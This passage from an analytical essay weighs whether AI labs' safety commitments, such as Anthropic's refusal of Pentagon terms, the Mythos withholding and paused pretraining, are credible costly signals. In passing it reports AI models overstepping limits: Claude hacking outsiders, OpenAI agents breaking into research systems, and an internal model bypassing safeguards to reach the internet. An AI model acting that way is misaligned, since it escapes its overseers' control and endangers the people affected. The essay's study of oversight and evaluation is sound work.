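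Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying this distinction, in which actors commit by tying their hands and signal by sinking costs. Someone who needs to test only a lab's behaviour should therefore prefer penalties and deposits to acts of sacrifice.

### Where labs differ from the model

The model has two types of lab, but real labs vary by degree. Suppose a third, half-hearted type cares somewhat about safety and would bear a net cost of 95 for the delay. With B at 100, the devoted lab and the half-hearted lab both delay. An outsider who had thought all three types equally likely can rule out the indifferent one, but still thinks the other two equally likely. A more demanding signal might separate them, if one exists. Sobel describes a case in which senders can't go beyond some maximum signal, so the lower types separate and the higher types all send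 the maximum. If several labs adopt every safety measure that people currently know how to ask for, outsiders won't be able to tell which of them would have done more.

A lab's concern can differ from one risk to another. It might sincerely want to prevent terrorists from using its models to make weapons but have little interest in whether AI concentrates power in a few companies. An expensive programme against biological weapons would be good evidence of the first concern and almost none of the second.

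The condition also assumes that trust is worth the same to both labs. Patell and Guest (2026) question this assumption in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs would be a poor signal, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from making its rivals feel safe. The same might be true of a lab that wants trust so that it can avoid scrutiny while it cuts corners. If trust were worth 100 to the sincere lab but 160 to the insincere one, the insincere lab would accept a delay that cost it 130.

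Patell and Guest also warn that future gains from powerful AI could far outweigh any cost that looks serious today. Their argument is about a country that has become too strong for anyone to punish, so it applies less to a lab that would still face courts and customers after breaking its word. But a lab whose leaders expect to escape those constraints might tolerate very large costs in the meantime.

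Spending money on safety is a poor signal of a rich lab's sincerity. If a lab had $100 billion in cash, a $100 million safety grant would use only 0.1% of it. The grant might do a lot of good, but the lab could easily pay for it out of its publicity budget. Outsiders can learn more when a rich lab gives up something it is short of, which in 2026 probably means time, computing power or control over its own decisions.

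Signals can reveal only what the sender knows, and a lab's leaders may be wrong about themselves. Executives who sincerely believe they would halt a dangerous project will accept a penalty for failing to halt it, because they don't expect to incur it. When the time comes, they may persuade themselves that the project isn't dangerous. Patell and Guest discuss a related problem in governments, whose intentions change as officials are replaced or change their minds. A lab's intentions can also change when it replaces its leaders or takes on new investors. In both cases, an honest signal is a bad guide to later conduct. A large enough penalty would still help, because it would give the self-deceived executives and their successors a reason to keep the promise.

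Some of the best evidence never reaches outsiders. A lab might turn down a lucrative contract because the customer wanted weaker safeguards, and the customer might insist on secrecy. Outsiders then couldn't count this real sacrifice in the lab's favour. If the lab leaked the story, outsiders would have to consider that it had chosen which refusals to leak.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, also points out that a public signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, customers and regulators. When a lab says that a model is too dangerous to release, a regulator may see caution and an investor may see an advertisement for the model's power. The investor's interest offsets some of what an insincere lab loses by making the announcement, so the announcement is weaker evidence of sincerity for everyone else.

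Rosenstock adds that companies don't choose which of their actions other people treat as signals. In March 2023, OpenAI published a detailed account of the risks of GPT-4. Four months earlier, it had released ChatGPT with much less ceremony, and competitors had rushed to respond. Google, for example, created a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews. Outsiders could reasonably give the ChatGPT release as much weight as the GPT-4 report, even though OpenAI had not meant it as a statement about safety.

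Finally, a sincere lab may have no workable way to signal its sincerity. Rosenstock notes that easy signals may require no real change in behaviour, while demanding ones may be incompatible with staying competitive. Spence found that there may be nothing suitable in between. If the workers in his model could buy education only in blocks of one unit or three, one would be too little to distinguish the productive workers, and three would not be worth it to them. A small lab may likewise have to choose between publishing a safety policy, which anyone can do, and stopping work for a year, which would bankrupt it.

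When a small, sincere lab can't afford a costly act, outsiders learn less both from its failure to act and from what richer labs do. Suppose a sincere lab would delay a release with probability 0.8 if it could afford to, but half of sincere labs can't. Sincere labs as a group then delay with probability 0.4. If insincere labs also delay with probability 0.4, perhaps because more of them have the money, the likelihood ratio is 1 and outsiders learn nothing from a delay. They can recover some of the information by comparing labs with similar resources, and by asking poor labs for signals that cost little money, such as giving inspectors unrestricted access to their offices.

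## Judging actual commitments as signals

An act passes the separating test if it is worth its cost to a sincere lab but not to an insincere one. An argument in October 2026 gave outsiders a good set of real acts to test. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed nine things Anthropic had done that made him wonder what kind of company it was. Dario Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the reply drew more than 800,000 views.

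### What each man listed

Four of Calvin's items concern speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power and spent heavily on speeding up its AI research, and Claude now led 26% of AI development tasks. Two more items concern weakened promises. These are version 3 of the scaling policy and the separate compliance framework, which contains nothing binding on internal use.

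The other three concern what Anthropic tells the government and the public. It had written to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back. After the White House Accord, it had said that "you can't do safety from second place". It had also given Congress the draft bill that leaked.

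Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled these last three better, and he took responsibility for them. As Mowshowitz reads him, he did not think they were an unreasonable number of mistakes. He described the first four as ordinary business that came before his September call for the industry to slow down, and he defended the two weakened promises as necessary for flexibility.

His own list began with Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. It also included the delay in releasing Mythos, a policy essay, the clash with the US defence department, support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. The remaining items were long risk reports and system cards, and a gift of 5% of the company's shares to a public benefit fund.

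Amodei conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these acts. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sacrificed a good deal and doesn't think any of the acts was a scheme. But he believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations left the company little choice, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If he is right, those acts are weaker evidence than they look, because a lab in the same position would have done the same whatever it cared about.

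### Why the lists don't cancel out

Amodei says his list far outweighs Calvin's, but the two are hard to compare because much of Calvin's list is not really evidence about motives.

Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to show that careful development is possible and so push rivals into matching it. In his November essay, Amodei writes that this works best for the leading company but also works to some extent for others, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A sincere lab with this strategy would buy a great deal of computing power, but so would a lab that only wanted money. The chip team is no better as evidence of sincerity, since OpenAI had already announced its own chip by July, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Both commitments are therefore about equally likely from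 either kind of lab, which means their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Actual commitments matter much more to someone judging only behaviour. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. Research and development can include safety experiments, so the figure doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on making its models more capable. Still, anyone who thinks speed is the main danger can hold this spending against the company without a theory about its leaders.

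The weakened scaling policy is Calvin's best evidence about motives, because Anthropic dropped a promise that would have been expensive to keep. But GovAI's reviewers, who at first reacted rather negatively, became more positive after reading the policy more closely. Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards, and it had added risk reports.

Each man also chose his own examples. Amodei had no reason to mention decisions in which Anthropic put profit first, and Calvin was not trying to list the company's sacrifices. An outsider will learn more by examining each act separately and asking what the lab gave up, whether it can undo the act, what a lab indifferent to safety would have gained from it, and which trait it is evidence of.

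### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company restricted military use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, both in its contract terms and through safeguards in the models. The Pentagon wanted those limits removed so that it could use the models "for any lawful purpose". After months of negotiation, the Pentagon made a final offer on 25 February 2026, which Amodei refused the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials had threatened to use a Cold War-era law to make the company comply.

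The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the news site Common Dreams. If that was true, the two sides were mainly arguing about who decides the limits on the military's use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic wanted to set its own, and the Pentagon thought the law's limits were enough.

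President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts disagreed with each other. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down and blocked the government-wide ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety.

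On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the Pentagon's decision reasonable. The majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

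Anthropic says in a lawsuit that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it has reason to choose a high figure there. But according to Nolan, it also warned investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The strength of a signal depends on what the company expected to lose when it acted. Reuters calls the designation unprecedented, so in February Anthropic may have expected to lose little more than the contract. Its conduct since then is better evidence, because by the summer it had a fair idea of what the dispute was costing and was about to sell shares to the public, but it still kept the two limits. It may have persisted partly out of pride, or because it believed that giving in so late would look worse than never having resisted.

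A lab indifferent to safety would also have gained something by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits that week, so a firm stand probably helps a lab attract and keep researchers. But it is hard to believe that this benefit would be worth billions of dollars to a company that cared only about revenue. Such a company could have accepted the terms and relied on secrecy about how the military used its models.

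The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will keep a stated limit under heavy pressure. It is weaker evidence that the company puts safety first. Amodei was eager to work with the military in other ways, and told CBS News that Anthropic had been the first AI start-up to serve the defence community in a classified setting, according to Fortune (2026). He objected to fully autonomous weapons on safety grounds, because today's models are not reliable enough, and to mass surveillance on civil liberties grounds, because it is incompatible with democratic values. Neither objection has much to do with whether Anthropic might lose control of a model it is training.

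Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon can be much stronger evidence that it is firm under pressure than that it would halt a dangerous training run. Suppose, using invented ratios, that a firm lab would be six times as likely to refuse the Pentagon as one that gives way. Someone who started at even odds should then be 86% confident that Anthropic is firm. If a lab that would halt a dangerous run is only 1.5 times as likely to refuse as one that would not, the same person, again starting at even odds, should be only 60% confident that Anthropic would halt. A reader who thinks refusing the Pentagon and halting a run take the same kind of courage would choose a higher ratio for halting.

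A company also faces different pressures in the two decisions. In the dispute, the pressure came from outside, and the public would have seen the company give way. Anthropic's leaders would decide in private whether to halt a training run. The pressure to continue would come from their own plans, and the public might never learn that they had considered stopping.

### Support for SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. Amodei now says that Anthropic played a key role in the law at a politically perilous time and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

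The political danger was real. A month later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture", or getting rules written to suit itself, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei replied with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), in which he stressed that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about the benefits and harms of AI. He would hardly have needed to publish that if he had nothing to fear from the White House.

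Anthropic gave up much less by obeying the law. When it published its compliance framework, it said that much of it had grown out of practices it had followed for years. This is consistent with Sacks's accusation, because a company can profit from a law that costs it little and its competitors a lot. But OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks too, and the law's revenue threshold exempts most newcomers, so it is hard to see which competitor the law was meant to hurt.

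OpenAI lobbied against the bill, so Anthropic would probably have opposed it too, or kept quiet, if it had cared only about business. Mowshowitz argues that by the time OpenAI called for stricter rules in August 2026, the balance of power over AI legislation had shifted towards people who wanted them. OpenAI therefore risked less by supporting regulation than Anthropic had a year earlier.

Anthropic can't repeal SB 53, but it can ask Congress to override it, and its leaked draft would have overridden parts of state law. Critics also point to SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, and the governor vetoed it anyway. Anthropic's defenders say the company was trying to turn a bill with no chance into one that might become law. Its critics suspect that wholehearted support from a leading lab would have made some difference. Anthropic's endorsement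 of SB 53 is fair evidence that it will accept transparency rules, but weaker evidence that it would accept a law that could stop it from releasing a model.

### Biological safeguards

According to Amodei, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and competitors sometimes use that strictness to win customers. He says the company adopted the filters after worrying results from trials that measured how much its models could help someone make such a weapon. He also says Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models to make one.

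Even a lab indifferent to safety would want some filters, because an attack traced to its model could ruin it. Having filters is therefore poor evidence of sincerity. Outsiders learn more from how much stricter the filters are than profit alone would justify, because a lab that strict is turning away honest customers to prevent an attack that might never be traced to it.

Unlike most items on Amodei's list, outsiders can measure how often a model refuses harmless biology questions. A biologist with accounts at several labs could put the same hundred harmless questions to each company's model and count the refusals. But a high count might only mean that the filter is imprecise. A lab with better engineers could stop just as many attackers while refusing fewer biologists, and its lower count would make it look less committed to safety. Evaluators would also need to test how often each filter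 stops dangerous requests, which most people cannot and should not do.

Anthropic also took almost a year to notice that these filters were off for its outside contractors. The delay is mainly evidence about its competence, though a lab that was really worried about biological weapons might have checked sooner.

Anthropic could relax the filters at any time, but it loses customers for as long as the filters stay strict, so keeping them strict for years would be better evidence than launching with strict filters. All of this evidence concerns misuse by other people, and a lab could worry a great deal about terrorists while hardly worrying about its models' own aims.

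### Export controls and Chinese customers

Amodei counts two policies on China among Anthropic's sacrifices. The company supports US export controls on advanced chips, and it refuses to sell its models to Chinese-controlled companies.

Support for export controls is weak evidence of concern for safety. Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, so the controls don't reduce its sales, and they hold back Chinese labs that compete with it. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that adversaries' access to American chips threatens the country's lead more than state regulation does. He may well be right, but a chief executive who cared only about market share could have made the same argument.

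OpenAI's behaviour, however, is some evidence that Anthropic gives something up by supporting the controls. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI has stopped supporting them, although it competes with the same Chinese labs. It presumably found that supporting them was no longer worth the trouble, and Anthropic may face similar trouble.

The cost of turning away customers is more obvious, since Anthropic loses what they would have paid. But some of those customers might be competitors or help them. Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. With a rival that close, even a lab indifferent to safety might hesitate to supply Chinese companies.

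People also disagree about whether these policies make the world safer. Those who think the worst outcome is an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI will count both policies in Anthropic's favour, while those who think rivalry between America and China makes labs hurry may count them against it. A sincere lab could hold either view, so the policies are mostly evidence of what Anthropic believes about geopolitics.

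### The gift of shares

Three days before Amodei's reply, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

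Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Huxiu, so the 5% of its stock committed to a public benefit fund would be worth about $48 billion. The company says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good once the founders' and employees' pledges are included, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

But Anthropic set the fund up as a wholly owned company rather than a charity, because this allows more kinds of giving. Until the fund gives something away, Anthropic controls the shares, and other stockholders have lost little. A gift to an independent charity would have been a much stronger signal, because Anthropic could not have delayed or redirected it later.

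An indifferent company would also have had good reasons to make the announcement that week. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, points out that Anthropic was preparing a record share sale while the public was growing more hostile to AI. In July, Huxiu reported that OpenAI was discussing a plan with the US government to put 5% of its own equity into a public fund, and wanted Google and Anthropic to give up 5% as well. Huxiu's explanation was that OpenAI wanted the government's backing and an advantage over its competitors. If that is correct, a lab could offer 5% of its equity for purely commercial reasons.

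The gift is better evidence of generosity than of caution, because the fund becomes more valuable as Anthropic grows and so gives nobody a reason to favour a pause. The founders' separate pledge to give away 80% of their wealth is more relevant. People who keep only a fifth of their gains have less to lose personally by stopping, though they might still want the rest for causes they care about.

### OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators

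When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever other labs did. Within hours Sam Altman wrote that this was a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, replied only "Dario is right" (Grech 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

Altman may have meant what he posted, but he risked almost nothing by posting it. A lab indifferent to safety would also have had good reason to write it, since silence would have made OpenAI look less careful than its main competitor. Two days later Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Defending the idea then would have been risky, and Grech observed on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had done so.

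Anthropic also gave up little when Amodei made its promise. It gave up more in October, when METR's team began work inside the company. Outsiders can judge OpenAI by the same standard, looking at when it admits evaluators and on what terms.

The call to slow down looks less like a sacrifice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei made it when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The leader has the least to fear from a slowdown if everyone slows down together. A third-place lab would send a more convincing signal by offering to stay in third place.

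### Ranking the commitments

The table ranks ten commitments, from least to most, by how much each should change an outsider's opinion of whether the lab has the trait in the third column. A lab without the trait could make the first commitment almost as easily as a lab with it, but the last plausibly separates the two kinds of lab.

| Rank | Commitment | Trait it bears on | Reason for the rank |
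|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators | Openness to scrutiny | A post cost nothing, and silence would have looked bad |
| 2 | OpenAI's reported talks about putting 5% of its equity into a public fund | Generosity | OpenAI had only discussed it, and it might have won the government's favour |
| 3 | OpenAI's call in August 2026 for rules stricter than SB 53 | Acceptance of regulation | It reversed earlier lobbying at a time when OpenAI needed to reassure people |
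| 4 | Anthropic's support for chip export controls | Views on geopolitics | The controls hold back its competitors, though OpenAI stopped supporting them |
| 5 | Anthropic's gift of 5% of its shares | Generosity | The sum is huge, but Anthropic controls the fund and announced it just before a share sale |
| 6 | Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control | Views on geopolitics, concern about misuse | It gives up revenue, but also avoids helping competitors |
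| 7 | Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 | Acceptance of regulation | It angered the White House while OpenAI lobbied the other way, but compliance was cheap |
| 8 | Anthropic's strict biological safeguards | Concern about misuse | It keeps losing honest customers, though some of the strictness may be clumsiness |
| 9 | Anthropic's admission of METR's embedded team | Openness to scrutiny | A lab with much to hide would risk more by it, but Anthropic can end the arrangement |
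| 10 | Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Firmness under pressure | It held out after the cost became clear, and an indifferent lab would probably have given in |

Reasonable people could rank several of these commitments differently. Someone who expects the public benefit fund to give away most of its shares within a few years should rank the gift above the endorsement of SB 53, because $48 billion is a lot of money even for Anthropic. Someone who thinks the company would have lost many of its best researchers by accepting the Pentagon's terms should rank the refusal lower, perhaps below the biological safeguards. Anthropic's internal discussions from February would help settle this, but outsiders haven't seen them.

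A deeper disagreement is about how much sincerity matters. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) infers Anthropic's plan from its conduct. CA23 believes Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and would then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. After that, it would finish the race and gamble on some decisive act to make the world safe. CA23 thinks the lead may turn out to be less than a month, which would leave very little time for the research.

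CA23 grants that Anthropic's models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A lab with this plan could sincerely make every sacrifice on Amodei's list. Someone who shares CA23's view of the plan would still want Anthropic to change course, and would have little reason to care whether the refusal of the Pentagon's terms ranks tenth or fifth.

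## Judging claims that something was held back for safety

Amodei's list of sacrifices included the delay in releasing Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. This is an example of a restraint claim, a lab's statement that it held back a model, a finding or a training run for safety's sake. Restraint claims are hard to judge because they are mostly about things that didn't happen. For example, customers can't try a product that a lab keeps to itself.

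### The four parts of a restraint claim

A restraint claim is true only if all of the following are true:

1. The thing exists and can do what the lab says it can.
2. The lab could have gained by releasing it.
3. The lab did hold it back, from its own staff as well as from the public.
4. Safety was the reason.

An independent evaluator with access to a model can test its capabilities. To estimate what the lab gave up, outsiders can look at what rivals earn from similar products, but they also need to know whether the lab had a finished product and enough computers to run it for customers. Anthropic never meant to release Model 2, for example, so keeping it off the market was not a sacrifice.

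Outsiders can see that a model is not on sale, but they need the lab's usage records to see whether its staff are using it.

Outsiders can almost never confirm why a lab held something back. A lab usually has several reasons for a delay, and its leaders may not know which was decisive. Internal messages could refute the claim that the reason was safety, for instance if executives had discussed only a chip shortage. The messages could rarely confirm it, because executives who expect outsiders to read them one day may write with that in mind. Usually, the best an outsider can do is work out what the lab would do next under each possible explanation and compare that with what it does.

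### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but said it would not release the full version because of "safety and security concerns". It released larger and larger versions over the following months and the full one that November. The blog post *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's stated reason and likens the episode to Mythos.

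GPT-2 did no obvious great harm, and many people now remember OpenAI's warning about it as a false alarm. A sincere lab can overestimate a danger, so a false alarm is mainly evidence of poor judgement. The bigger weakness in OpenAI's claim that it withheld the model for safety is that it gave up very little by doing so. It had no commercial product at the time, and withholding the model brought it far more publicity than a normal research release would have.

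Anthropic had more to lose by holding back a model in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. CSET read the delay as a costly signal of restraint.

In hindsight, Anthropic gave up a great deal by delaying its chatbot, because it might have had the first popular one. But it probably didn't expect to lose so much, because in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone knew how many people would want to talk to a chatbot. Anthropic was also a small company that might have struggled to serve millions of users. The delay is still some evidence of restraint, but weaker evidence than ChatGPT's later success suggests.

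### What Anthropic held back in spring 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment. This was the first time the company had carried out such a review before letting staff use a model.

The public learned of the model from the data leak on 26 March. DataLearner AI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card深度解读* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that a leaked draft described the model as far ahead of all others in hacking. Anthropic had therefore already decided before the leak to present the model as dangerous, and did not invent the danger to explain the leak away. But the draft was for a blog post, so it is no more candid than anything else the company writes for publication.

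Anthropic announced the model on 7 April with a 244-page system card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published such a card without selling the model. DataLearner AI reports that about 50 companies and institutions, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and briefed US government agencies on what the model could do.

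Anthropic kept the model from the general public but used it internally. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the announcement, describes heavy use for coding, generating data and other work, some of it without frequent human involvement. Staff used the model in research and in training other models.

Whether the limited release counts as restraint depends on which danger a person fears. Someone who mainly fears criminals with a powerful hacking tool can reasonably say that Anthropic held the model back, but someone who fears that AI will speed up or sabotage AI research should say that Anthropic held back nothing that mattered. Anthropic's report covers only the risks from use inside the company, because Anthropic thought the limited release had reduced the risks from outside use so much that the report did not need to consider them.

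### What the UK institute confirmed

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had early access to Mythos Preview and could check its capabilities. It had run the same kinds of tests on earlier models since 2023, so it could compare the models fairly. *That Mythos moment*, an explainer by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute's task was not to judge Anthropic's motives.

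In one set of tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

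A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, based on industrial equipment, which the April version had failed. An outsider who relies on a test of a withheld model therefore has to check which version the evaluators tested, because the lab may keep improving the model while withholding it.

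These results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than its predecessors, but weaker evidence that releasing it would have been a disaster. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Anthropic had also said that the model found thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was among the critics who thought the company had left out evidence that outsiders needed. To judge this figure, a reader would want to know how many of the reported flaws were false alarms, how much work human experts did to confirm the rest, and how many of the confirmed flaws older security tools would have found. The institute's tests could not provide this information, because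 they measured how well the model attacked targets built for testing.

### Marketing, scarce computing power or safety

Sceptics offered two other explanations for the delay. One was marketing, since announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is effective advertising. The other was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone. If so, it gave up little by holding the model back. Both explanations could be true even if Anthropic was also worried about safety.

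The institute's tests rule out the possibility that the safety claim was just marketing for an unremarkable model. Marketing could still have been a motive, because a powerful model is also easier to advertise.

Anthropic's next release, one model in two forms, is more informative. Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and was at first available only to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* shows that people in the industry were discussing the release by late June.

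The two forms are the same underlying model, so they probably cost about the same to run. A shortage of computing power could explain why the public had to wait until summer, but not why Fable 5 refuses to help paying customers with hacking. Concern about misuse explains the refusals better, but so does fear of lawsuits or of the government's response to a serious attack, and a lab indifferent to safety would share those fears.

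Outsiders can learn much less from the release about the reason for the spring delay. Whether Anthropic was waiting to finish its safeguards or to get more chips, it would have released a model once the wait was over, and it would probably have added safeguards even if it had been waiting for chips. To tell which it was waiting for, outsiders would need two dates that Anthropic has: when the chips came into service and when the safeguards passed their tests.

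A later release doesn't show whether the caution was necessary. Some critics treat it as proof that the danger was never real, but the partners had used the time to find and repair flaws, and the public got a version with safeguards. It doesn't prove the defenders right either, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### Slowed training

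A lab's claim that it slowed training is harder to check than a claim that it withheld a model, because an evaluator has nothing to test. To confirm a delay, the evaluator would need to know what the lab would otherwise have done, and usually only the lab has seen the original schedule.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026, within nine hours. A lab can endorse a slower pace without slowing down, but OpenAI had already published some figures about its pauses that summer. The pauses began after its AI agents broke into its own research systems.

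凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, reports that the share of OpenAI's chips going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the week after OpenAI moved Astra to a more secure environment in August. The chips going to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If these two groups account for all the chips counted, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of them, and total use fell by only about 2%.

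OpenAI therefore slowed work on the models it thought most dangerous but hardly reduced its computing overall. This may have been sensible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both numbers, since the first alone would have suggested a far bigger slowdown. An auditor with the company's usage logs could check the numbers. But they are weak evidence of sincerity, because almost any company would restrict a system after a break-in. OpenAI delayed training again in September, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this too followed an incident, in which an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet.

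Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next Claude model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to safety projects.

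Without an incident, the delay looks more voluntary but is harder to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders would see the same thing either way. The transfer of 100 people is harder to explain as part of the normal training cycle, though only the company can confirm who moved and for how long.

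Anthropic's share prospectus offers some support. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) shows that on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay, the company told investors about a training delay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic said in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights. The company also warned that such measures might hold back its growth.

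It isn't clear whether this was the delay that Amodei described, though Anthropic could easily say. If it was, Anthropic had disclosed it to people who could sue over a false statement before he used it to argue for regulation, so the company is unlikely to have made it up. But in that case he also gave a fuller reason than the one EconoTimes reports, citing alignment as well as theft. If there were two delays, Anthropic slowed down more than either document suggests.

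Even a real delay may not reduce the danger much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week pause in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

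These views are compatible. Six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead, which would make the delay a real commercial sacrifice, but it may still do little to postpone the dangers that worry Lifland. Outsiders can judge Anthropic's sincerity by what the delay cost the company, but to judge whether it made anyone safer, they need to look at the research that continued in the meantime.

Amodei also announced an experimental rule that would be easier to check. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland expects this rule to matter more than the six-week delay. He estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research. An embedded evaluator could check whether staff used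 the model too early, because the company has said in advance what it will not do. The evaluator would still need to watch how Anthropic decides when training has finished and which research counts.

People readily suggested worse motives than safety. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the public reaction, quotes someone who thought Anthropic wanted a protected position like that of a chartered bank, and that OpenAI wanted a freeze before it ran out of money. Neither company could disprove such theories by publishing its training schedule, because a real delay can still serve a commercial purpose.

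### The withheld cryptographic findings

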